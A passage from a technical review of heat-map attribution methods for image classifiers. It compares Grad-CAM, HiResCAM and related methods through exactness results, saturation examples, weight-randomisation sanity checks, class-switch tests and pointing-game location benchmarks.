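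Draelos and Carin checked whether Grad-CAM and HiResCAM differ in trained networks. They took a ResNet and a DenseNet, replaced the pooling with an extra convolutional layer, and retrained the networks on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with 20 classes of object. The average distance between Grad-CAM and the exact map ranged from 0.63 for sofas to 3.03 for aeroplanes, both in the ResNet. HiResCAM's distance was zero by definition, because the exact map is the HiResCAM map. The methods therefore disagree in trained networks, but the distances don't measure how often the disagreement would mislead someone. It probably would have in two examples from chest scans, where the network had detected lung abnormalities and HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, but Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and the body wall.

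The guarantees at the last convolutional layer are as follows.

| Head | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|
| Average pooling, then one linear layer | exact | exact |
| One linear layer with a weight for each location | not exact in general | exact |
| Several layers with ReLUs between them, as in VGG16 | no guarantee | no guarantee |

Draelos and Carin state the last limit and recommend choosing a network with a suitable head when the explanation matters. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists HiResCAM as complete at each layer, meaning that its values add up to the change in the score from a baseline. This claim is too strong without the condition on the head, because a head with two layers is enough to make completeness fail.

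### Why a gradient does not give the effect of a deletion

Suppose two patches provide evidence of strength a and b for a class, and the score is

y = min(1, a + b)

with a = b = 1. A small network can compute this score as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b). Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use the same kind of example to illustrate saturation, the levelling off of a score. Here the total evidence is 2 and the score needs only 1, so both gradients are zero. Deleting one patch leaves min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, which is no change. Deleting both removes the whole score.

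| | a | b | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times value, as in HiResCAM | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Actual fall in y after deletion | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The gradient correctly gives an effect of 0 for deleting either patch alone, but it also gives 0 for deleting both, which actually lowers the score by 1. Shrikumar and colleagues point out that occlusion with one small square has the same fault. Integrated Gradients assigns 0.5 to each patch, which adds up to the correct total, but deleting one patch does not lower the score by 0.5. No pair of patch values can match all three deletions by simple addition, because both values would have to be 0 and their sum would have to be 1.

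If the network stores a and b in its last feature maps, Grad-CAM produces a blank map. Ablation-CAM's result depends on whether a and b are in the same feature map. If they are, zeroing that map removes the whole score, so the map gets a weight of 1. If they are in two different feature maps, each map gets a weight of 0.

Multiplying the gradient by the input value can also overstate the input's effect. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a unit that computes ReLU(x − 10). At x = 11, its output and gradient are both 1, so gradient times value gives 11, but setting x to zero lowers the output by only 1.

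*CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) justifies CAM methods differently, using Shapley values. The Shapley value of a part is the amount it adds to the score, averaged over all the orders in which the parts could be added. In our example, whichever patch comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 0.5. The paper proves that HiResCAM gives the Shapley values of the feature cells if we replace the score with its first-order approximation, which assumes that the gradient stays the same as at the original image. The same holds for Grad-CAM when the chosen layer feeds into average pooling.

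However, the approximation assumes that a cell adds the same amount whatever else is present, and therefore that no cells are redundant. It gives each patch 0 instead of 0.5. Cai also proposes ShapleyCAM, which adds second derivatives, but these are also zero on the flat part of this score. The theorem helps explain what HiResCAM approximates, but an exact result still requires the score to be linear in the features.

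### Why a feature cell is not an image patch

Even an exact map describes the effect of deleting feature values, but readers of a heat map usually want to know about the pixels underneath. In VGG16, each cell of the last 14 by 14 grid covers 16 by 16 pixels on the heat map, but its receptive field (the pixels that can affect it) is 196 pixels wide in an image only 224 pixels wide. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes this mismatch. A cell over the lawn could be bright because of the dog's head several cells away.

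Pixels near the middle of the receptive field usually matter most. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) found that influence falls off roughly like a bell curve and that the effective area is only a fraction of the full field. This tendency helps to explain why the usual display often looks sensible, but it is not guaranteed to hold. *FAME* (2026) used its own mapping method to test the assumption that a cell depends only on the pixels beneath it, and rejected it. In a 101-layer ResNet, different cells depended on regions of different sizes. In deep face-recognition networks, cells at the top of the grid drew on the centre of the face.

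Bilinear interpolation blends a cell only with its neighbours. To reduce the problem, *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) instead spreads each cell's value over a bell-shaped area that matches its effective receptive field. Padding, the border of extra values that many convolutional layers add, causes a further difficulty. *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification* (2022) explains that cells correspond exactly to image patches only in a network without padding. Even then, a patch can cover most of the image. In the paper's example, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 16 cells, each corresponding to a patch of 200 by 200 pixels.

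Another option is to build a network whose cells have small receptive fields. Brendel and Bethge (*Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, 2019) limited a variant of ResNet-50 to patches of 33 by 33 pixels and made it ignore their arrangement. On ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs with 1,000 classes, the correct class was among the network's top five answers 87.6% of the time. Nothing outside a patch can change that patch's evidence, so the patch's influence is much easier to work out.

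A linear head does not prevent saturation in earlier layers. Suppose a single cell computes min(1, a + b) from two patches in its receptive field, where a and b are both 1. CAM correctly gives the effect of deleting the cell on the logit, but painting over either patch alone would leave the logit unchanged. A map that is exact for the cells can therefore fail a test of causal validity on the image itself.

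### Heat in a region that cannot affect the score

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that Grad-CAM can highlight a part of the image that has no effect on the score. Their theorem concerns a small network for greyscale images, with one convolutional layer of V filters, a ReLU, max pooling (which keeps the largest value in each small block) and one linear layer. They set the linear layer's weights for the lower half of the pooled grid to zero, which cuts that half off from the logit. They draw the filters and the remaining weights independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation τ. If V is greater than 20, the expected Grad-CAM value at cell (i, j) satisfies

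E[L(i, j)] ≥ ((V − 20)/√V) · √(h′w′/(16π)) · (τ²/(hw)) · ‖m‖

The feature maps have h by w cells before pooling and h′ by w′ after it, with h′ even. The vector m holds the pixels in the patch that the filter covers at (i, j), and ‖m‖ is the square root of the sum of their squares. The bound is the same in both halves of the image. Unless the patch is completely black, its expected Grad-CAM value is positive, even where the network has no connection to that patch.

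This happens because Grad-CAM weights each feature map in proportion to the sum of its connected linear weights, which all come from the upper half, and applies that same weight to the lower half. For any fixed set of filters, the weighted sum at a cell is a normal random variable with mean zero. The ReLU removes the negative values, so the average of what is left is positive.

The theorem proves that Grad-CAM can give a nonzero value to a region whose importance is zero, but not that it tends to rank such a region highly. Before the ReLU the expected value is zero, and at any given cell in the lower half about half of these random networks would show no heat.

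The theorem also covers only untrained networks. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this the main limitation, though they cite work showing that some networks stay close to their initial weights during training. They add that a single linear layer has been the dominant choice of classification head since ResNet. But ResNet averages each feature map before the linear layer, so all locations in a map share one weight and no choice of weights can disconnect only the lower half. The theorem does not apply to this head, and Grad-CAM is exact for it.

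To test whether the problem survives training, the researchers trained a VGG16 on ImageNet without the last max-pooling step and with the dead strip covering the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows. The network's top prediction was correct 66.5% of the time, compared with 71.5% for the same network with nothing disconnected. The researchers say the loss is small because ImageNet's subjects are usually near the centre.

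They made two sets of 100 test images, each with one image per animal class. For STACK-MIX, they joined the top 170 rows of one ImageNet photograph to the bottom 54 rows of another from the same class. The join is obvious, so for STACK-GEN they used ChatGPT and the image generator DALL·E 3 to produce pictures of one animal stacked on another of the same kind. They cropped these so that one animal was mostly inside the dead strip.

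Their measure divides the strength of the map inside the strip by the strength of the whole map, where strength is the square root of the sum of the squared values. The ratios for the strip and for the rest of the image do not add up to 100%, so the result is not a share of the total heat. A uniform map would score √(54/224), or about 49%.

| Method | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 51.7% | 55.8% |
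| Uniform map, for comparison | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Opti-CAM | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8% | 28.5% |
| XGrad-CAM | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Grad-CAM | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Score-CAM | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| HiResCAM | 0% | 0% |

Opti-CAM searches for the feature-map weights that give the masked image the highest class score. Every method in the test except HiResCAM applies one weight to a whole feature map, and all of these methods put heat in the strip. The share of Grad-CAM's heat in the strip was less than half that of a uniform map, so most of its heat was in the part of the image that could affect the score. That share varied a lot between images, with a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points on STACK-MIX. These images are a hard test because the strip contains an animal that activates the right features. A strip of plain lawn might have attracted less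 heat.

HiResCAM avoids the fault because it multiplies each feature value by that cell's own gradient, which is zero for a disconnected cell. LayerCAM was not in the test, but it also multiplies by each cell's own gradient, so it would give these cells zero at the same layer. Disconnected cells get zero with any head, including VGG16's three dense layers, although with that head there is no guarantee for HiResCAM's values in the connected cells.

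HiResCAM makes the opposite mistake. Its maps were blank over the bottom 61% of the image, although only the bottom 24% could not influence the score. The lowest connected row of cells sits over pixel rows 65 to 80, but its receptive field reaches down to row 170. More than a third of the image could therefore influence the score but got no heat.

The experiment shows that the fault occurs in a trained network with reasonable accuracy. An ordinary VGG16 also gives different locations different weights, so averaging the gradients still causes errors, but their size is harder to judge because there is no region of known zero importance to measure them against. In a ResNet, this error does not occur at the last convolutional layer, but it can occur at earlier layers, where the gradients vary from cell to cell.

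### Whether the impossibility theorems cover Grad-CAM

The main theorem in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that attribution methods satisfying two requirements, completeness and linearity, can do no better than random guessing at predicting how a model responds when a feature changes. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated Gradients meets both requirements, as does SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. Sarpong and Commey summarise the paper as a proof that no attribution method can meet a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but the main theorem is about methods that do meet its requirements.

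A model with one feature shows the idea. Let the input be x = 1 and the baseline 0, with f(0) = 0 and f(1) = 1. Completeness forces the attribution to be f(1) − f(0) = 1. Near x = 1, though, the function could be rising, falling or flat, and the attribution would be the same. Bilodeau and colleagues extend this to many features. For any behaviour near the input and any attribution value, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both. Any test that uses only the attribution to decide between two behaviours must then satisfy

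specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where both rates are for the worst model in the class. Ignoring the model and tossing a coin does equally well.

The theorem does not cover Grad-CAM, because Grad-CAM is not complete, nor does it cover CAM or HiResCAM on a suitable head. Those two methods divide the logit exactly only because the head is linear, and the theorem requires a class of models that can be nonlinear. Bilodeau and colleagues note that most attribution methods describe a linear model correctly.

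In their experiments on three image datasets, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) all performed close to random guessing. The experiments did not include Grad-CAM, and they concerned changes to individual pixels, a much finer question than whether a region matters.

A simpler argument does apply to Grad-CAM. Compare the score min(1, a + b) with a second score that is always 1. At a = b = 1, both have the same feature values and zero gradients. Grad-CAM, LayerCAM and HiResCAM use only these values and gradients, so they produce identical maps for both scores. But deleting both patches lowers the first score to 0 and leaves the second at 1. Without further knowledge of the head, these maps therefore cannot guarantee anything about the effect of a large deletion. This is a worst case, and trained networks may rarely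 come close to it, but only experiments can show whether they do.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a plain gradient can show whether a model is sensitive to a feature, if the change in that feature is small enough.

One response to redundancy is to score groups of features. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features individually can fail even on very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and gives a positive result for scoring groups. In the saturation example, a score of 1 for the pair would be correct, although no combination of separate scores was.

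Another option is to run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to check whether a model responds to small changes in any of ten pixels, with no false alarms and more than 90% of real effects detected, provided that the model's output cannot change faster than its input. Testing one chosen region with one chosen replacement takes only one extra run, which gives exactly the D(R) that the heat map was supposed to predict.

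## Controlled tests with randomised models and built-in answers

For most trained networks, researchers can't calculate a correct heat map to compare with Grad-CAM's. Controlled tests get round this by using cases where researchers know part of the answer beforehand. If they replace the network's learned weights with random numbers, the map should change. If they train a network on pictures in which one object determines the label, the map should mark that object. If they generate maps for two classes from the same photograph, the maps should usually differ.

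### Randomising the weights or the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two checks in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that many later studies have adopted. For the weight check, they drew maps for a trained network, replaced its weights with random values, and drew the maps again for the same images. In the cascading version, they started with the layer that produces the logits and worked back towards the input until they had replaced all the learned weights. This took 17 steps on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. They also randomised one layer at a time, leaving the others intact.

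The label check trains a new network on shuffled labels until its answers match those labels for more than 95% of the training images. The network can do this only by memorising, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If a method draws the same map for this network and for one trained on correct labels, we can't learn from its maps how the images relate to their labels.

To compare two maps, the researchers computed the rank correlation of their pixel values, both with and without signs. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and pattern in small windows and equals 1 for identical images. Another measure compared the directions of the edges in the maps.

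These measures can disagree. After the top layers of Inception v3 were randomised, the signed rank correlation for Integrated Gradients fell almost to zero, but the map still showed the outline of a bird. Integrated Gradients multiplies gradients by pixel values, and an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the image.

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM hardly changed. For an X-ray of a child's bones, guided backpropagation gave nearly the same picture for a trained network and a random one. Its maps also looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a network that has one 3 by 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions. The gradient at a pixel then depends only on which of the nine nearby units are active. The same units are active throughout a uniform patch of lawn, so the gradient is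 constant there. It changes at an edge, where the pattern of active units changes. This happens whether the filter is random or trained.

Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM passes both checks, and that its maps became more disconnected when the labels were random. However, its SSIM scores for Inception v3 were at the top of the range, close to those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. The pass therefore depends on the other measures and on how the maps looked. Grad-CAM's SSIM scores were probably high because the SSIM windows were only five pixels wide. An enlarged Grad-CAM map is almost flat over five pixels, and SSIM gives a high score to two nearly flat patches of similar brightness.

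### How similar is too similar?

Other measures can also mislead when maps are smooth. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) describes a transformer with built-in maps that had a cosine similarity of 0.963 before and after full randomisation, where 1 means proportional values. Yet the top tenth of the patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. Judged by the cosine alone, the maps would have seemed not to depend on the weights.

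Grad-CAM passes more clearly when the maps are compared by rank correlation. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, the correlation between original and new Grad-CAM maps for 40 images of apple plants was 0.39 after randomising only the classifier layer and 0.18 after randomising the whole network. SmoothGrad's correlation was still 0.75 after randomising the classifier layer. *Playing the network backward* (2026) reports a similar test on 565 ImageNet photographs, in which Grad-CAM was among the methods with correlations closest to zero on convolutional networks. LIME kept an edge similarity of about 0.86 on two of the networks because the small segments it scores come from the image itself.

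A similarity score also needs reference points. *Classification of Foot-and-Mouth and Lumpy Skin Disease in Cattle* used the map of a different image from the same class as a floor, and the agreement between maps from two halves of a set of 25 classifier layers as a ceiling. If the correlation stays near the ceiling after randomisation, the map does not depend on the network.

In *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) used a similar baseline for chest X-rays. They trained Inception v3 networks to detect pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pneumonia, randomised them completely, and compared the maps from before and after by SSIM. A method passed if this score was lower than the average similarity between 50 random pairs of different patients' maps from the trained network.

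| Method | Pneumothorax: after randomisation | Threshold | Pneumonia: after randomisation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.430 | 0.435 | 0.369 | 0.542 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.355 | 0.359 | 0.234 | 0.299 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.409 | 0.627 | 0.494 | 0.564 |
| Plain gradient | 0.250 | 0.239 | 0.173 | 0.200 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.306 | 0.239 | 0.230 | 0.212 |
| XRAI | 0.814 | 0.631 | 0.723 | 0.646 |

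XRAI, which adds up Integrated Gradients over regions of the image, was the best of the eight methods at locating the disease but failed this test on both datasets. Grad-CAM passed on both, but on pneumothorax its margin was only 0.005, with a standard deviation of 0.106, while the plain gradient failed by 0.011. Differences this small are a poor basis for accepting one method and rejecting the other. Guided backpropagation also passed, contrary to Adebayo and colleagues' result, but only once every layer was randomised.

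*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020), a shorter study of the pneumonia data, randomised the labels as well as the weights and found that Grad-CAM was the most sensitive of the methods to both changes. *Can We Trust Saliency Maps to "Explain" Deep Learning Algorithms* (Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues, 2023) applied Arun and colleagues' criteria to networks that detect abnormalities of the arm and hand in bone X-rays. But in this study Grad-CAM failed the weight check, while plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and a smoothed version of Integrated Gradients passed. The result for a method can therefore change with the dataset, even when researchers use the same criteria.

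### Objections to the weight check

Guided backpropagation is the standard example of a method that fails the weight check, yet it can do well in tests that alter the image. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues blurred the patches that each map ranked highest in 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Blurring the patches chosen by guided backpropagation lowered the class score substantially more than blurring those chosen by plain gradients or Integrated Gradients. Binder and colleagues found two explanations for this.

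One is that noise gets excellent scores. Part of the SSIM formula is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two independent noise patterns have an expected covariance of zero, which makes this term close to its minimum for patches that don't vary in opposite directions. Plain gradients in deep networks are noisy, so their maps look very different after randomisation partly because they would look different anyway. A researcher who ranks methods by how much their maps change will favour the noisy ones.

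Randomising the top of a network leaves much of the rest as it was. The lower layers still respond strongly to the same parts of the photograph, and these responses tend to dominate the layers that follow. Binder and colleagues proved that if two groups contain equally many activations, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other, random weights give the weaker group the larger positive total with a probability of at most about 3%. In networks such as ResNet, skip connections also carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a ResNet-34, the logits before and after were strongly correlated. If the network's behaviour has not changed much, a faithful map should not change much either.

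The argument also applies to Grad-CAM, although Binder and colleagues did not include it in this comparison. Randomising only the classifier layer changes Grad-CAM's weights αₖ but not the feature maps Aₖ. This may be why the correlation in *FedXCrop* was still 0.39 at that stage and fell further once the middle layers, which shape the feature maps, were also randomised. Binder and colleagues recommend using the check only to test whether randomisation has an effect, not to rank the methods that pass.

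Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to fix the check. Their "smooth" version averages each map over 50 noisy copies of the image to remove some of the noise before the comparison, and randomises the model's layers starting from the input side. The largest gap in SSIM between methods narrowed modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on a ResNet-18, so the noise that averaging can remove accounts for only a small part of the gap.

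Their "efficient" version drops the comparison between maps. It measures the complexity ξ of a map by the entropy of its values (how evenly they are spread over a set of bins) and reports the relative increase after full randomisation:

q = (ξ(random) − ξ(trained)) / ξ(trained)

A positive q means that the map became more disordered when the network was randomised. This measure avoids the bias of SSIM, but entropy depends only on the map's values, not their positions. If randomisation moved the bright area from the dog's head to the lawn without changing the mix of bright and dark cells, q would be zero.

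Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object to the choice of images. They ask whether replacing a trained network with a random one causes the map to change, and argue that the task confounds the answer because it determines both what the trained network learns and which images the researchers test. MNIST images, for example, contain only a handwritten digit. The map of a random network may highlight the digit because nothing else is there, and a good map of a trained network should highlight it too, so the two maps can match even when the method is sound.

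Yona and Greenfeld therefore average the change over several tasks:

Λ(x) = Σₜ (S(x; Mₜ) − S(x; M′)) · Pr(t | x)

S(x; Mₜ) is the map of image x for a network trained on task t, M′ is the random network, and Pr(t | x) is the probability that an image like x belongs to task t. One task was to recognise which digits had their bottom half erased. For the network trained on this task, the guided backpropagation map of a complete digit now differed clearly from the random network's map.

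The term "confounding" is debatable here, because Adebayo and colleagues set the weights themselves and kept the image fixed. But the experiment shows that a method can fail on one task and pass on another. Binder and colleagues cite *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) as further evidence of this. Yona and Greenfeld tested only plain gradients and guided backpropagation, so their results neither confirm nor overturn Grad-CAM's pass, but they do make it less impressive. If guided backpropagation can also pass on a suitable task, the check may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

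Sarpong and Commey call the randomisation checks necessary but not sufficient. They are necessary because a method that never responds to the weights cannot distinguish a network that uses the dog's head from one that uses the lawn. This requirement applies to the method across many networks and images, because a single map may correctly stay the same if the randomised network still responds to the same region.

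A useless method can easily pass the check. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with the network's weights and display the resulting noise. Every change to the weights would produce a new map, but no map would contain information about which regions mattered. Grad-CAM can also pass the check and still be wrong. In the two-by-two example, its values depend on the network's gradients, but it assigns no heat to a cell whose deletion halves the logit.

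Some applied studies nevertheless treat a pass as proof that the maps are right. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* randomised three networks layer by layer, found that the SSIM of the Grad-CAM maps fell, and concluded that the maps were reliable. The fall supports only the narrower conclusion that the maps depend on what the networks learned.

### Building the answer into the image

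To test whether a map marks the right place, researchers need a network whose evidence they control. Yona and Greenfeld made one by training a ResNet-18 on pairs of small ImageNet pictures pasted side by side, until it was right about 77% of the time. The label depended only on one picture in each pair, which came from classes such as espresso and banana. The other picture came from classes such as baboon and payphone. In their examples, plain gradients and guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for the trained network, but marked both pictures for a random one.

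*Introduction to Computer Vision* reports a comparable result for Grad-CAM, using a network that learned a white square in one corner of the image as a shortcut. The network scored 98% on test images with the square and 63% on clean ones, which confirms that it relied on the square. When the square was present, Grad-CAM's peak always fell inside it, and the plain gradient's peak did so 96% of the time. On clean images, Grad-CAM's peak landed on the empty corner much more often than the plain gradient's, which landed there 56% of the time. A constant map with its peak in that corner would score 100% on both sets, so the test needs the comparison network, which never saw the square in training.

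Rules with more than one step are harder to show in a heat map. If a mark in one corner decides whether the network should use the shape on the left or the one on the right, the answer depends on both the mark and the chosen shape. A map that shows only the shape looks sensible but omits the mark. In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2022) generate synthetic scenes in which they control how complex the network's reasoning is, and report significant limitations in existing methods.

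In *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022) control the network's connections instead of its training. They arrange photographs in a grid and let only certain cells influence the output, so any heat in the other cells is an error. They also compare all methods at the same layers, since a method can look better because people usually apply it at a later layer. Grad-CAM can put heat in cells that cannot influence the output because it uses a single weight for each feature map, as in the masked VGG16 experiment. LayerCAM and HiResCAM avoid this error at the layer where the connections end.

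In *FunnyBirds* (2023), Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth use computer-drawn birds made of separate parts, so they can redraw the same bird without its beak or wings. They estimate how much the missing part mattered from the change in the network's output, then compare that estimate with the importance the heat map gives the part. Of these designs, this is the closest to the definition of causal validity, and it leaves no blacked-out area in the image. Redundancy is still a problem if the beak or the wings alone can identify the species.

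*CAMBench-QR* (2025) checks whether CAM maps of QR codes fall on the corner squares and other structures whose positions the format fixes. This layout is a weaker source of truth than an intervention, because a network could learn to recognise QR codes by their overall texture, and a faithful map would then spread its heat well beyond the corner squares.

### Switching the class

The class-switch check needs no retraining and no artificial scene. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, sampled 1,000 ImageNet images for each of four networks and kept those the network classified correctly. For each image, they drew one map for the top-ranked class and one for the second-ranked class, then computed the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each. In the table, "yes" means that their statistical test showed the median overlap to be below one half.

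| Method | ConvNeXt | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 | DenseNet-201, last convolution | DenseNet-201, final normalisation layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Grad-CAM++ | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| LayerCAM | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Ablation-CAM | no | no | no | yes | no |
| Score-CAM | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| CASE | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Grad-CAM's p-values on ResNet-50 and VGG-19 were about 1. In this one-sided test, a value that high means the overlaps tended to be above one half, so the "no" for these two networks reflects more than weak evidence. The maps for two different classes typically shared most of their brightest pixels. On ConvNeXt the p-value was 0.87, which is inconclusive.

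DenseNet-201 looks like an exception at its last convolution, but not at the normalisation layer just before pooling. Williamson and colleagues found that fewer than 20 channels were typically active at the convolution, compared with about 1,050 at the normalisation layer. They suggest that the few active channels are more specific to each class, and conclude that a layer nearer the classifier is not always better. But heat maps at the last convolution may instead differ between classes because they leave out most of the evidence, including the part that the classes share. Each convolution in DenseNet-201 appends its output to the earlier feature maps, and the last one supplies only 32 of the 1,920 that reach the classifier.

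Similar maps for the top two classes can also be correct. The two classes are often closely related. If both are dog breeds, for example, the evidence for each may be on the dog's head. Grad-CAM is exact for the last feature maps of a ResNet-50, so an overlap there means that both logits depend on the same cells. The maps still do not show why the network scored one class higher than the other.

CASE tries to isolate that preference. It averages the gradients of the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target, and removes the part of the target's gradient that points in the same direction:

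γ⊥ = γ − (⟨γ, γ̄⟩ / ‖γ̄‖²) · γ̄

Here γ is the target's gradient with respect to the feature maps, γ̄ is the average for the confused classes, and ⟨γ, γ̄⟩ is the sum of their products. The new maps overlapped much less, but low overlap alone does not make them better, because two maps of pure noise would share only about 5% of their brightest pixels.

Williamson and colleagues therefore also removed the brightest 5% of pixels and measured how much the network's confidence in the correct class fell. On ResNet-50 the average drop was 0.141 for CASE and 0.136 for Grad-CAM, and the difference was not statistically significant on any of the four networks. Features that two classes share can matter as much to the network's confidence as features that separate them, so a map can become more specific to a class without predicting the drop in confidence any better. The comparison also had no null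 control.

### From controlled scenes to photographs

Most of the randomisation studies show that Grad-CAM depends on the network's weights, yet the class-switch check shows that it can respond weakly to the class. The formula allows both results, because randomising a whole network changes the feature maps and their weights αₖ, while switching the class changes only αₖ. If the same strong features are active over the dog in every case, many different values of αₖ will still highlight the dog. Similarly, Grad-CAM can find a compact cue that dominates the score, such as the planted square, and still put heat on a similar-looking region that has no influence, such as the disconnected cells.

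Good results in artificial scenes carry over best to photographs that resemble them. A white square is a single sharp cue in a known place, much like a watermark or a hospital's label on an X-ray, so Grad-CAM's success with the square is some reason to use it to search for such shortcuts. That success is weaker evidence that Grad-CAM works on an ordinary photograph of a dog, where the head, fur and legs can stand in for one another and the background may also contribute. A failure in an artificial scene shows that a fault can occur, but how often it occurs there depends on how the researchers built the scene. Rao and colleagues' disconnected cells, for example, are a hard test because they contain whole photographs.

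Controlled tests usually change the network as well as the images, because researchers train a new classifier to plant a cue or impose a rule. That classifier may rely on simpler features than one used in a hospital or factory. Moving Grad-CAM by a few operations in DenseNet-201 reversed its result, which suggests caution even about a single trained network. Someone who wants to rely on Grad-CAM for a particular classifier therefore needs to test it on that classifier, at the layer they plan to use, with the kind of photographs it will receive.

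## Location tests against centre and edge maps

Location tests are easy to run on ordinary photographs because they need only boxes or outlines around the objects, which many datasets already include. However, a map that is simply bright in the middle of the frame often scores well too.

### What the scores reward

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (2016) introduced the pointing game. Its score is the hit rate, the share of maps whose brightest pixel lies on an object of the chosen class, averaged over the classes. The original version widened every object by 15 pixels so that coarse maps such as CAM's would not be disadvantaged. Only the brightest pixel counts, so a map that marks just a dog's nose scores the same as one that covers the whole dog.

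The usual measure of overlap with an outline is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = |H ∩ T| / |H ∪ T|

Here H is the set of pixels brighter than some threshold and T is the set of pixels on the object. Suppose a dog fills 40% of the frame. A map that marks only its head, which fills 10% of the frame, has an IoU of 10/40 = 0.25, although every marked pixel is on the dog. A central blob that covers 40% of the frame and has three quarters of its area on the dog has an IoU of 30/50 = 0.6. If the classifier relies only on the head, the head map is the better explanation but gets the lower score.

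IoU also depends on the threshold. Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, proposed pixel average precision (PxAP) to avoid choosing one. At a threshold τ, precision is the fraction of marked pixels that lie on the object, and recall is the fraction of the object's pixels that the map marks. Lowering the threshold in steps gives

PxAP = Σₗ precision(τₗ) · (recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁))

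A map gets the maximum score of 1 if it ranks every object pixel above every background pixel. Random noise gets a score about equal to the fraction of pixels that lie on objects.

Pointing and overlap tests can rank the same two methods in opposite orders. Excitation Backprop, which passes a class score back through the network's positive connections, has a basic version and a contrastive one that, for example, subtracts the map for "not a zebra" from the map for "zebra". With GoogLeNet, the contrastive version scored 85.1% in the pointing game on PASCAL VOC 2007, compared with 79.3% for the basic version. But it did worse at drawing a box around the main object in ImageNet photographs, failing on 57.0% of them, compared with 38.7% for the basic version. The contrastive map tends to mark only the most distinctive part of an object, which is enough for the pointing game, but a box drawn around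 that part is too small.

### How well the middle of the frame does

People usually put their subject near the middle of a photograph and often fill much of the frame with it. The 2016 study therefore included a control that always points at the centre of the image. The table compares the control's pointing scores with those of three methods on GoogLeNet. COCO has more crowded scenes and 80 classes. In the hard subsets, the objects of the chosen class cover less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present.

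| Map | VOC 2007 | VOC 2007, hard | COCO | COCO, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre point | 69.5% | 42.6% | 27.7% | 19.4% |
| CAM | 80.8% | 61.9% | 41.6% | 35.0% |
| Plain gradient | 79.3% | 61.4% | 42.6% | 36.3% |
| Contrastive Excitation Backprop | 85.1% | 72.3% | 53.8% | 48.3% |

CAM's score nearly halves between VOC 2007 and COCO, but its lead over the centre point grows from 11.3 to 13.9 percentage points. The score fell because the photographs were harder, not because the map was less informative. Layer-wise relevance propagation, another well-known method, was tested on a different network and scored 68.1% on VOC 2007, below the centre point's score.

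*AtomEx* (Tredowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) corrects for object size by dividing precision by the object's share of the image. A random mask then scores about 1 whatever the object's size. This does not correct for centring, because a central blob still scores well above 1 if the objects are in the middle.

An edge map would be another useful control, since an edge filter can find a bird against a plain sky. None of the location studies in this section used one, so where a heat map scores higher than the centre map, contrast may explain part of the difference.

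### CAM methods after fair tuning

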